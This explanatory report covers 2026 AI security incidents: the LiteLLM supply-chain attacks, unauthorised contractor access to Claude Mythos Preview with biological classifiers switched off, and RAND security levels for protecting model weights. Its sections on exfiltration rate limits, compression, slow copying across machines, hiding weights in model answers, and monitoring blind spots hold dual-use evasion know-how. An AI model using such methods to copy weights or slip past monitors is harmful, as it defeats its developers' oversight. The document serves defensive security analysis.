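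CloudSEK (2026), another security company, reported a slightly higher count, more than 2,500 organisations. It stresses that an organisation's appearance in the data doesn't prove that anyone broke into it. CloudSEK also refers to about 434,000 affected build pipelines, but Help Net Security describes nearly the same number as stolen files. One pipeline can produce many files, so the number of pipelines is probably much lower. The count of organisations, however, could be too low, because many files contain working passwords but nothing to identify their owner.

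Australian police charged two men from the Perth area on 26 August. Police allege that both were "principal participants" in TeamPCP, and the two face 14 charges between them (Martin, 2026, *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree*). LiteLLM's problems continued after the arrests.

On 21 October an unidentified attacker published another malicious version, 1.107.0. LiteLLM had rebuilt its release system after March, but the improvements did not stop the attack. Dholakia's *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* lists these improvements, which include isolated build environments, publishing without permanent credentials and signed releases.

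*How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (The Vanguard USA, 2026), which summarises the company's final analysis, traces the compromise to an exposed key. On 27 May someone put a file containing the master key to an internal AI-agent platform in a public repository. Staff flagged the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it. On 10 October the attacker used it to get into the platform and take an access token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. That token let the attacker control all of the company's repositories, and the attacker went on to steal tokens from two engineers.

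Normally, only an account tied to one laptop in LiteLLM's office could publish a release. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* explains that the company had relaxed this rule a few days before the attack so that two engineers could send customers daily bug fixes. Two-person approval did not stop the attacker, who had stolen tokens from two people and used one to start the release and the other to approve it.

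Some early reports say instead that the tokens leaked through log files. LiteLLM suspected this at first, and corrected it on 23 October.

About 49,000 downloads followed in under two hours, according to the security company Wiz. Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud accounts to see which AI models the accounts could run. As of 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach resulting from this release.

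### Which defence would have broken which link

The March attack could succeed only if the malicious Trivy got into LiteLLM's build, the stolen token worked, and the malicious LiteLLM got into users' systems. The October attack needed only a hijacked release process and users who installed the result.

| Defence | Effect on the March attack | Effect on the October attack |
|---|---|---|
| Dependencies fixed by hash | Keeps out the malicious Trivy, and protects LiteLLM's users | Protects users |
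| Short-lived credentials | Leaves no reusable PyPI token to steal | None on the release itself, because the attacker controlled the release process |
| Publishing tied to a verified build | Exposes the direct upload to PyPI | None, because the release came through the official process |
| Build provenance | Exposes a release with no build record | Exposes the wrong source repository |
| Component inventory | Finds affected systems afterwards | Finds affected systems afterwards |
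| Signed models and datasets | Breaks no link, but helps show whether anyone altered training data | Breaks no link |

**Fixing dependencies by hash.** A dependency is software that another program needs to work. A project usually specifies each dependency by name, and perhaps by version, and installs whatever the package index supplies. A lock file adds a cryptographic hash of each package, and the installer rejects any file that doesn't match. A version label isn't enough, because the attackers in the Trivy attack could make old labels point to new code. LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-packed copy of the software, used fixed dependencies, and its users were safe in March.

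A lock file can also pin a malicious version if the developer updates at the wrong moment. PyPI therefore recommends a "cooldown", a setting that refuses packages published in, say, the past three days. That would have blocked all three malicious LiteLLM versions. However, urgent security fixes need an exception, and a cooldown relies on someone else to find the problem. Users sent PyPI 13 reports about the March packages. If every user had been waiting three days, discovery would have depended on the researchers who scan new uploads.

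**Short-lived credentials.** After the March attack, LiteLLM adopted PyPI's Trusted Publishing system. A build service such as GitHub identifies the running project and workflow to PyPI, which issues a token that soon expires. If LiteLLM had used this system in March and run its security scan in a separate environment, the malicious Trivy would have found no publishing token. The October attack didn't require a publishing token and depended instead on permanent keys on the agent platform and in GitHub. Cancelling the exposed master key there in May would have blocked the attacker's route.

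**Verified builds and provenance.** Trusted Publishing can also attach an attestation, a signed statement of which workflow produced a package. The March uploads had bypassed LiteLLM's workflow, so a user who checked for an attestation would have noticed that it was missing, but attestations don't protect users who don't check for them.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an open standard for how far such records can be trusted. Its first build level requires a record of the build to exist. The second requires a hosted build service to create and sign the record, which makes it harder for the developer's own staff to forge. The third also requires the service to isolate builds from one another and to keep its signing key out of reach of the commands a project runs during its build.

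The October release left a trace of this kind. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the build record for the Docker image listed its source as "Berri-AI/litellm", while the real repository is "BerriAI/litellm". A person could easily miss the extra hyphen, but an automatic check that compared the two names would have rejected the image. The attacker might still have passed that check by putting the malicious code in the real repository, to which the owner's token gave full access, because the build record would then have been accurate.

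**Component inventories.** A software bill of materials lists every component in a product, including those that other components bring in. It doesn't block attacks, but it lets a company find out in minutes whether it runs version 1.82.7. Users without one had to search their build logs, and LiteLLM published scripts to help them. An inventory can also confirm that a product doesn't contain a compromised component. On 11 May a different attack put malware into a version of mistralai, the Python package of the French AI developer Mistral. LiteLLM could tell its users that they were safe because its code doesn't use that package. Inventories can list models and datasets as well, which would help a company trace every product it had built on a model later found to contain a backdoor.

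### What a signature proves

A digital signature lets a customer check that a file is exactly what the signer approved. Here is a version with numbers small enough to follow. A data supplier delivers four ratings: 5, 2, 4 and 3. As a toy fingerprint, it adds them up and keeps the last digit, so 14 becomes 4. The supplier has a secret number, 7, and has published two others, 3 and 33. To sign, it raises the fingerprint to the power of 7 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33:

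4⁷ = 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 16

The supplier sends the ratings with the signature 16. The customer checks it with the public numbers:

16³ = 4,096, which leaves a remainder of 4

This matches the fingerprint of the ratings. If someone changes the 2 to a 5 on the way, the ratings add up to 17, the fingerprint becomes 7 and the check fails. Real systems use a cryptographic hash instead of a sum, because a sum stays the same when two ratings are swapped. They also use keys so large that nobody can feasibly work out the secret number from the public ones. A developer can sign a model's weights in the same way.

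The signature cannot show that the ratings were honest. If a corrupt contractor had given a 5 to an answer that deserved a 1, the supplier would have signed the rating and the customer's check would have passed. For the same reason, a signed model may still have learned from poisoned data.

A signature also doesn't help if the attacker controls the signing. LiteLLM (2026) acknowledged that its pipeline had "built, signed and published" the malicious October release. By 15 November the company had replaced its stored signing key with "keyless" signing, in which a signing service gives each approved workflow a temporary certificate. This leaves no permanent key to steal, but an attacker who takes over the approved workflow can still get a valid signature.

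Signatures on training data are most useful when they are made early and checked somewhere else. Each contractor could sign their own work, and the customer could store on its own systems a hash of every batch it receives. An intruder who later changed the supplier's copy would then have to break into the customer's systems too to hide it.

The evidence from Mercor points to copying, which signing does not prevent. A supplier can limit the harm by deleting task designs and grading criteria once the customer has them, storing each customer's projects under separate credentials, and using code names so that a stolen file doesn't reveal whose model it was for.

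## Unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 a small group used Claude Mythos Preview without permission. Anthropic had withheld the model from the public because of its skill at hacking. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group used that person's access and guessed where to find the model. Nobody has reported that the group copied the model's weights. In August Anthropic disclosed that contractors had misused access to the model in April, but it isn't clear whether this was the same incident.

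### The launch and Bloomberg's report

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, but journalists at Fortune had already learned of it from a publicly accessible database. In testing, the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, and written working attacks that exploited them. Anthropic therefore offered it only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, so that they could fix important software before attackers had a comparable tool. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model on launch* (2026) lists 12 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic itself, and mentions around 40 further organisations. According to Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did*, CISA, the US agency that protects critical computer systems,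 was not among them. Anthropic didn't plan to make the preview generally available, although it hoped to release models of the same class later.

On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people had been using the model since the day it was announced. They belong to a private channel on Discord, a chat service, where members collect information about unreleased AI models. The story relied on documents and on one anonymous source familiar with the matter. The group also showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, which are good evidence that it had access.

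The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* attributes the access to the credentials of a group member who worked as a contractor for Anthropic. The group still had to find the model. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) says the members guessed its location from what they knew of Anthropic's past practices, some of which had leaked in the breach at Mercor. Other accounts say they guessed a web address, which they could do because Anthropic named its models' addresses consistently.

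The group said it had regularly used Mythos Preview to build simple websites, not for hacking. One member also claimed to have access to other unreleased Anthropic models. The claim of harmless use rests mostly on the group's word, because a demonstration that proves people have access can't show what else they did with it.

Anthropic told Bloomberg it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", meaning systems in which a supplier's staff work for the company. At that early stage, it had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or gone beyond that environment.

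### The vendor incident in Anthropic's Risk Report

Anthropic published a Risk Report on 14 August, covering events up to 15 July. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) gives the fullest summary of an incident revealed by an outside tip in April. A few contractors at data-labelling vendors, which supply people to write and rate training examples, had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used it to reach models outside their assigned work. The access lasted several weeks and, for about two of them, included Mythos Preview without the classifiers that normally block help with biological weapons.

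Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the access route the same day. It reported that nobody had taken model weights, reached customer data or broken into its core networks. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) adds that the flaw was in a data collection platform, and that the contractors' requests went through the vendor environment instead of the production API that ordinary customers use.

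| | Discord group | Incident in the Risk Report |
|---|---|---|
| People involved | A small group, including an employee of a contractor | A few contractors at data-labelling vendors |
| Way in | The contractor's access and a guessed web address | An API key obtained through a platform flaw |
| Access to Mythos Preview | From 7 April until at least shortly before Bloomberg's story of 21 April | About two weeks |
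| How it came to light | A source and the group itself spoke to Bloomberg | Someone outside Anthropic sent a tip |

These could easily be two descriptions of one incident. A contractor might have obtained the key through the flaw, and the group might then have guessed the address at which to use it. The outside tip could have been Bloomberg's request for comment, which would also explain the two weeks. But ai.rud.is, The Next Web and *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) all describe the vendor incident without linking it to the Discord group, and none suggests that Anthropic did. The means of access also differ, with a stolen key in one account and a colleague's borrowed credentials in the other. Tens of thousands of people worked on Anthropic's vendor platforms, so two separate groups could have gained access to the same model that month.

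### Using a model and holding its weights

Someone who uses a model through an account exchanges text with a computer that someone else controls, and the weights stay on that computer. The developer can cancel the account, limit the number of requests, record them and block dangerous answers. None of this works against someone who has copied the weights. They can pass the copy to others, and the developer cannot delete it.

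Anthropic could therefore end the vendor incident in 90 minutes. If the contractors had copied the weights, closing the flaw would have prevented further theft, but they would still have had a working model. Developers guard weights separately for this reason. Anthropic's security plans from October 2024, which it still publishes with its safety policy (Anthropic, 2026), proposed that staff should need a colleague's approval to access the weights and that this access should be temporary. An API key for querying the model doesn't meet these requirements or give access to the weights.

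Cancelling an account, however, doesn't take back what its users have already received. If someone used Mythos Preview to find an unknown flaw in a browser, they would still know about the flaw after losing access, and could exploit it until the browser's makers found and fixed it.

Users can also keep the model's answers and train another model on them, which developers call distillation. The copy is usually weaker than the original, but it has none of the developer's outside safeguards and nobody can revoke it. thezvi considers this a much greater worry than biological weapons in the vendor incident, though without evidence that it happened. Anthropic counts an extraction as successful if someone collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and they make another model measurably better at certain high-risk tasks. A script that received one answer every 30 seconds would need

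10,000 × 30 seconds = 300,000 seconds, or about 3.5 days

to collect that many. Two weeks was long enough for a script, but a few contractors typing by hand would have fallen far short. Anthropic's logs should show the difference, since 10,000 requests from one labelling account would be hard to miss. The company did review the logs and judged the risk low. But it gave that judgment in the part of the report about biological and chemical weapons, so it doesn't settle whether anyone collected answers for training.

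As one defence against distillation, Anthropic uses a smaller model to paraphrase the notes a model writes between its actions, because those notes are useful for training an imitator. As of mid-July, the company applied this only to Fable 5, a later model, so users of Mythos Preview in April would have seen the original notes.

### Why a restricted model may have fewer safeguards

A blocking classifier is a separate program that reads a user's request and the model's answer, and stops the answer if it looks dangerous. It isn't part of the weights, so a developer can switch it off for some accounts and leave it on for others. Anthropic later used this approach to sell two products with identical weights. Fable 5 has broader blocking and is open to the public, while Mythos 5 is available only by invitation.

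People who work on an unreleased model often need its filters turned off. Testers can learn little about whether it could help someone make a biological weapon if a filter stops every question. Raters have to see bad answers to mark them down. Security staff at a partner company may ask the model to attack a copy of their own software, and a classifier can't easily tell that request from a criminal's. The public safeguards may also be unfinished, which was one reason Anthropic held back Mythos 5 until those for Fable 5 were ready.

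Anthropic's 2024 plans allowed the company to adjust safeguards for certain partners, such as safety testers, after checking how trustworthy they were and whether their work was beneficial. It described this vetting as a "compensating control", meaning that careful selection of users makes up for weaker filters. This approach is sensible if the developer knows who the users are.

Anthropic's Risk Report disclosed that from May 2025 to April 2026 its biological classifiers had not run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms. About 50,000 people had used these platforms, in around 133 million exchanges, and the vendors had vetted them, not Anthropic. Many vendors could not have screened out even people trying to make known kinds of weapon. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job testing its models at one of these vendors.

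A software setting meant only for internal use switched off the classifiers' blocking and the record of what they would have flagged, so reviewers had nothing to look at. This probably explains why the contractors with the API key found Mythos Preview without those classifiers. This was a mistake, not an attack, but it removed a protection that would have mattered during an attack.

Anthropic later had another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, search everything people had typed during those eleven months. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and all but 62 of the others came from deliberate safety tests. Staff read the 62, along with 30 of the test conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse. That is fairly reassuring, provided Sonnet 5 flagged the dangerous conversations. Anthropic concluded that other gaps of this kind were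 now more likely, and raised its assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low".

### Which controls failed and which held

A well-designed system doesn't rely on outsiders being unable to guess a model's web address. The server should check who is making a request and whether that person may use the requested model. If it checks only identity, anyone with a valid login can reach every model whose address they can work out. The Discord group's success suggests that the check on model permissions was missing or too permissive, at least for this contractor's access.

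The vendor incident points to the same weakness. The contractors could use models outside their assigned work, so their key can't have been limited to the models they needed. A key for rating one model's answers should fail when someone uses it to request another model. The safest arrangement is to give each key a list of permitted models that is empty by default, so that no key can access a newly launched model until someone adds it to that key's list.

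The Next Web describes the Discord case as a gap between Anthropic's controls and a vendor's, and as a vendor security failure as much as a governance failure at Anthropic. That is fair with regard to the contractor's credentials. But a developer decides which models to connect to a vendor's systems, and it can withhold its most dangerous one even if the vendor manages its accounts badly.

The separation between the vendor's systems and Anthropic's seems to have held. Anthropic says that neither the Discord group nor the contractors crossed from one to the other, and that the contractors did not reach customer data. If vendor accounts had worked on Anthropic's main network, the same borrowed login or stolen key could have given access to much more than the model.

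As far as anyone has reported, monitoring did not catch either case in time. Bloomberg learned of the Discord group from a source, and Anthropic learned of the contractors from a tip. Without analysing what people typed, an alert could have flagged a labelling account that suddenly requested a model it had never used, or one account in use from several places at once. Anthropic's 2024 plans also included decoys, such as fake weights, that no honest employee has a reason to touch. A fake model at an easily guessed address could have exposed the Discord group at its first wrong guess.

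Anthropic's 90-minute response was fast, but it made up very little of the time the model was exposed. If Mythos Preview was reachable for 14 days, halving the response time would have shortened the exposure by 45 minutes, while detecting the access in half the time would have shortened it by about a week. A fast response is still useful because it limits the damage once monitoring detects unauthorised access.

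### Whether a restricted release restricts anything

David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the leak "was bound to happen". Thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, he reasoned, and each addition to the list made a leak more likely. Suppose 50 organisations each let 50 people use the model. If each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of letting an outsider in, the chance that at least one does is

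1 − 0.999^2,500 ≈ 92%

If each person's chance of causing a leak is 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one leak falls to about 22%. Lindner is right that the number of people with access matters, but a developer can also reduce each person's chance of causing a leak, for example by tying accounts to company laptops. He also focuses on the partners, whereas the Discord group got in through a contractor, and Anthropic's vendor platforms had many more users than the 2,500 in this example. Limiting the number of partners gives little protection if far more people who work for suppliers can reach the same model.

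Lindner also claimed that if a random Discord group could get in, China already had. He offered no evidence, and a state may find getting in easier or harder than a staff member who already has a login. But the public knows about the Discord group only because people talked to a reporter, and spies or criminals would have kept quiet. Tech Brew more cautiously notes that there is no guarantee other groups haven't also used the model.

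The known harm is very small, which supports a milder reading of the incident. The group built websites, Anthropic closed the contractors' route, and nobody is known to have taken the weights. But these assurances come from the group and from Anthropic, which can report only the misuse it noticed, and its monitoring had apparently missed the contractors for weeks.

Anthropic restricted the preview to give defenders a head start, and a leak to a few hobbyists doesn't take that away. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had used the preview to find and fix 271 flaws by the time of Bloomberg's story. If Anthropic had released the preview publicly on 7 April, every attacker could have started looking for the same flaws that day. The restriction almost certainly kept most attackers out, and because users never had the weights, Anthropic could still remove anyone it caught.

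The access restriction was much weaker as a reason to relax other safeguards. Anthropic relied on vetting to make up for the missing classifiers, but vetting doesn't protect against users the developer doesn't know about. A safer preview would keep the classifiers on by default and turn them off only for named testers whose work requires it, using keys that don't give access to any other model.

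## How well OpenAI and Anthropic protect their model weights

OpenAI and Anthropic can probably stop most criminals from stealing their model weights, but not the most capable state intelligence services. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed both companies at or just below level three on RAND's five-level scale. Anthropic had already conceded in August that its protections did not cover the most capable state attackers. Theft of the weights would be more serious than the unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview, because Anthropic could end that use by cutting off access, whereas a developer cannot take back a stolen copy.

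### How RAND classifies attackers and their methods

RAND (2024) set out the scale in *Securing AI Model Weights*, after interviewing 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at leading AI companies. The scale covers only the theft or copying of weights, so a company with a high level may still be vulnerable to poisoned data or sabotage.

RAND focused on weights because a thief who has them doesn't need the data, chips and expertise required to train a model. The thief needs only the model's architecture (the structure of calculations that the weights fit into) and enough computing power to run it. RAND estimated that running a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens, while training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million.

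The researchers collected 38 ways of getting at weights and sorted them into nine classes:

- running unauthorised code, usually by exploiting a software flaw
- compromising credentials, for example by tricking an employee into revealing a password
- undermining the access-control system itself, such as through a weakness in its encryption
- bypassing the main security system, perhaps by finding a less protected copy of the weights
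- attacks specific to AI, such as training an imitation on the model's answers
- difficult access to data or networks, for example by wiretapping or by picking up the signals that equipment gives off
- physical access, from planting a small device to an armed break-in
- supply-chain attacks
- human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion and getting an agent hired

A company cannot make up for weakness in one class with strength in another. Excellent software security doesn't help if an employee takes a bribe, or if someone plugs in a doctored USB cable of the kind RAND found on sale for $180.

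The experts then estimated how likely each method was to work for five grades of attacker. They judged that eight of the 38 were probably beyond amateurs, criminals and ordinary insiders but feasible for states. These estimates apply to a single operation, and a persistent attacker can try again. If one operation has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts succeeds is

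1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

### The five security levels

Each security level corresponds to one grade of attacker and includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should withstand | Characteristic measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack indiscriminately | Multi-factor login; access logs; permissions limited to what a job requires |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept on servers and off laptops; hardware security keys; outside security reviews |
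| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Approval by more than one person for sensitive access; software that lets staff use the weights without copying them; decoys |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Limits on outgoing data built into hardware; confidential computing; four independent layers of security |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network; supervision of everyone with access; eight independent layers of security |

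The last two levels differ in how much effort the attacker makes. The leading states can mount what RAND calls standard operations more than 100 times a year. They mount only a handful of top-priority operations, which RAND compares to the work of 1,000 experts over several years with a budget of up to $1 billion. In 2024 RAND concluded that nobody could yet reach SL5, partly because some of the necessary equipment did not exist.

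The step from SL2 to SL3 is especially important because SL2 doesn't cover insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks to a company at that level.

RAND offers its lists of measures as a starting point, not as a standard that a company can formally pass. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, differed over the details of SL3, and disagreed much more deeply about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Whether a company has reached SL3 is therefore a judgement, and two competent reviewers could easily disagree about it.

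### The December 2026 reviews

The Financial Times attributed the ratings to two people familiar with the matter. According to the Reuters version of the story in Daily Sabah, Reuters could not independently verify it, and neither company immediately commented to the agency. The accounts in Daily Sabah, ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) and Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* do not identify the reviewers, give the date of the reviews or specify which models and systems the reviewers examined. That last omission matters because a company may guard its newest model much more closely than an old one.

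Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied security at OpenAI and Anthropic, told the *Financial Times* that the two companies "are not even fully at Rand SL-3", and that this is well below what they need against a state such as China. Rosen is also research director at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, according to newmoney. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency (NSA), said the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

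Neither company disputed the rating in its reported reply. Anthropic said that it had invested heavily in protecting its weights, that more investment was needed to counter advanced state-backed threats, and that government and industry needed to work together. OpenAI said that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools.

The story appeared in the same week as an NSA warning about encryption. According to Gupta, US officials had disclosed that the two companies had developed software that could break some encryption standards. Officials described the risk as neither immediate nor widespread. Still, a state that collects encrypted messages hoping to read them later would have a reason to want such a model.

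The reviews assessed how well the companies could resist an attack. As newmoney points out, they did not find that anyone had stolen a model.

### What is known about the companies' own measures

Anthropic's own account supports the rating. According to ai.rud.is's summary of the weight security appendix in Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, the company designed its current protections to withstand criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. It did not design them to withstand sophisticated insiders, or governments that can chain together previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic added that no leading AI developer met a standard that covered these attackers.

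Anthropic calls these protections ASL-3, a level on its own AI Safety Levels scale, not RAND's. They are meant to stop nearly the same attackers as RAND's SL3, but RAND also expects SL3 to work against disgruntled employees. If the "sophisticated insiders" Anthropic excludes include ordinary engineers with extensive access, its protections fall slightly short of SL3 by design, but they may meet it if the term means only trained spies. This ambiguity could explain why the reported rating was "at or just below" SL3 rather than a single level.

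The appendix lists ten controls. Several match RAND's SL2 and SL3 measures, including hardware security keys, approval by two people for access to weights, and automated detection of unusual activity. Others allow only approved programs to run, make privileged users of cloud systems log in again every hour, and limit how fast data can leave. The last resembles an SL4 measure, although RAND wants that limit built into hardware. Anthropic blacked out its caveats on six of the controls without saying which, so outsiders can't tell how well each one works.

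Anthropic doesn't protect every model equally. Its *Risk Report* (February 2026) includes controls against weight theft among the ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model. Claude Sonnet 4, an older and weaker model, had only the less extensive ASL-2 protections. This is sensible if the weaker model would be of little use to a thief, but a single rating for the whole company can hide large differences between models.

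OpenAI's measures are harder to compare with the rating because the available detail comes from people inside the company, not from an assessment OpenAI published. Babel's *FT* relays what they told the Financial Times in July 2025. OpenAI had adopted a "deny by default" policy to protect its weights, under which no system could connect to the internet without specific approval. It also kept much of its technology on computers cut off from outside networks and required fingerprint scans for some rooms.

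OpenAI had also reduced the number of people who knew about new algorithms. While it was developing its o1 model under the code name Strawberry, staff had to check that a colleague belonged to the project before discussing it in a shared office. Some of these measures belong to RAND's higher levels, but they don't contradict the December rating. A company needs every measure in a level to reach it, and the sources described OpenAI's policies without showing how consistently it applied them.

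### How limits on outgoing data slow a theft

A leading model is a very large file, which gives the defender an advantage that most victims of data theft don't have. Suppose a model has one trillion parameters and the developer stores each in one byte. The weights then take up

1,000,000,000,000 × 1 byte = 1 terabyte

A fast data-centre connection that carries 10 gigabytes a second could send this out in 100 seconds. At 10 megabytes a second, it would take

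1,000,000 megabytes ÷ 10 = 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours

At 100 kilobytes a second, it would take 100 times as long, or about 116 days.

The limit doesn't detect anyone by itself. It gives other defences time to work. If the security team checks its systems once a month and each check has an even chance of noticing the theft, three checks during the 116 days would give a detection rate of

1 − 0.5³ ≈ 88%

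A theft that took 28 hours would probably be over before the next check.

A thief can shorten the wait by compressing the weights. Rounding each parameter to half a byte often makes a model only slightly worse and halves the size of the file:

| Outgoing rate | Full file (1 terabyte) | Compressed file (0.5 terabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 megabytes a second | 28 hours | 14 hours |
| 100 kilobytes a second | 116 days | 58 days |
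| 10 kilobytes a second | 3.2 years | 1.6 years |

The developer can allow for this by setting a lower limit. A thief who uses several machines at once is a bigger problem. If 100 machines hold the weights and each may send 100 kilobytes a second, the thief can take 10 megabytes a second, and the theft again takes 28 hours. The limit therefore has to apply to all the machines together, and the developer has to know where every copy is.

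A thief can also avoid setting off alarms for sudden bursts of traffic by copying the weights slowly, especially from machines that answer customers. A service that sends out one trillion tokens a day, at about four bytes each, would produce 4 terabytes of ordinary text. A thief taking 100 kilobytes a second would add 8.6 gigabytes a day, or about 0.2% of the traffic. The same transfer would stand out on a research cluster, where very little data needs to leave.

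This difference may explain some of the disagreement among RAND's experts. Some thought output limits were extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely disrupt legitimate use. On machines that serve customers, the developer can make a limit more precise by comparing outgoing data with the number of tokens the model should have produced. A thief who controls the machine could still try to hide pieces of the weights in answers sent to their own account, but that would be slow and complicated.

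None of this applies to someone who carries the data out of the building. A portable drive that writes one gigabyte a second could copy the whole terabyte in about 17 minutes. RAND's measures against this include guards, searches for unauthorised devices and, at SL4, a ban on bringing devices near the machines that store the weights.

Network limits also do little to protect small secrets. In a later report, RAND extended its levels to algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge behind AI progress. These are much harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. At about three kilobytes a page, 2,000 pages of text come to 6 megabytes, which could be sent out in a minute under the limit of 100 kilobytes per second.

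### Confidential computing, isolated networks and restricted staff access

Encrypting stored weights protects them if a disk is stolen, but a computer normally has to decrypt the weights to use them. Someone who controls the computer while it is using them can copy them from its memory. Confidential computing uses special hardware to prevent this. Before the machine receives the weights, its processor produces a signed statement of what software it is running. A separate key service compares the statement with a list of approved software and releases the decryption key only if they match. The processor then decrypts the weights inside a protected area that the machine's administrators cannot read.

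RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that this was a strategic next step towards securing weights, but in mid-2024 it was not yet ready for production. It isn't among the ten controls that ai.rud.is lists for Anthropic. The method would stop an administrator who copies the machine's memory, but not someone who gets a malicious program onto the approved list or finds a flaw in the approved software or the chip.

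Cutting a network off from the outside, often called air-gapping, removes the routes that most hackers use. RAND recommends it for all weights at SL5 except those in production, which customers need to access. Isolated networks still need updates and equipment from outside, and an attacker can tamper with these. RAND includes attacks on isolated networks among its 38 methods, and cites Iran's nuclear programme as a heavily protected target that attackers breached.

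RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes a way to run a model for users at SL5. The design divides the data centre into separate zones and connects them through data diodes, devices whose hardware lets data travel in only one direction. Requests and answers would use different links, each with its own strict rules. The designers would also prove mathematically that the most important components behave as specified. Operators would have to accept limited connections and software that is hard to change, so the design would suit a finished model better than one still in development.

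Restricting staff access reduces the number of people whom a spy can bribe, threaten or impersonate. Some of RAND's experts insisted that a company cannot secure its weights without cutting the number of authorised people to the low tens. Others considered that unnecessary or unworkable. Separating permission to use the weights from permission to copy them resolves part of the disagreement, because a researcher may need to run a model and change how it behaves but rarely needs to download the file. An interface that permits only approved operations lets hundreds of people do their work while very few can read the weights directly. Those few remain a risk, as do the people who maintain the interface.

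### Evidence from actual attacks

In late July 2026, three researchers from Hacktron, a security company in India, got into the ChatGPT and Codex accounts of some users of OpenAI's community forum. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* describes how they used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to find flaws in Discourse, the third-party software that runs the forum. Opus 4.8 could not exploit the flaws, but Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 the same night, and the researchers had access to the accounts by the next day.

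Some of those accounts belonged to OpenAI employees, who had connected them to internal email and other services. The researchers could read conversations with ChatGPT and said they could have reached the connected services too. They were taking part in OpenAI's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report security flaws, and also hoped to get access to one of OpenAI's less restricted hacking models. OpenAI thanked them, cancelled the affected login tokens and reduced what such tokens can do.

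The researchers did not reach any weights, and a forum login gives no direct access to the systems that store them. CBS News goes too far in suggesting that a state could probably steal the weights because a small company got into these accounts. But an employee's email could help an attacker find out who has access to the weights and write a convincing message to one of those people. The forum software did not meet RAND's SL3 requirement that suppliers be as secure as the company itself.

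Speed is the more worrying part of the case. Mohan Pedhapati, one of the three, estimated that the work would have taken him two to three months without AI. With AI, the team took less than three days. If he is right, AI made the attack at least 20 times faster. RAND graded attackers in 2024 largely by how many skilled people, how much time and how much money they had. A small group with a strong model may now be able to do what used to take a larger group. If so, a defence that met SL3 in 2024 could fall below it without changing. Anthropic similarly warns in its August report that attackers' capabilities are improving faster than defences.

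The best-documented insider case is that of Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer who copied confidential material to his personal Google Cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. Prosecutors said he pasted it into the Notes application on his work laptop and converted the notes to PDF files before uploading them. He was also founding an AI company in China, and while he was there, someone else scanned his badge at a Google building to make it look as if he were at work. According to The Hacker News' *Ex-Google Engineer Convicted for Stealing 2,000 AI Trade Secrets for China Startup* (2026), Google discovered the scheme in late 2023, about a year and a half after the first upload, when it learned that he had given a public presentation to investors in China.

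Ding, a former Google engineer, took more than 2,000 pages about Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. He took no model weights. A jury in San Francisco convicted him in January 2026 on seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government.

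The department's announcement is now out of date on the second charge. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that the judge threw out part of the verdict on 20 August. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, he found that the evidence did not prove Ding knew or intended, when he took the files, that doing so would benefit the Chinese government. The seven theft convictions remained. On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*.

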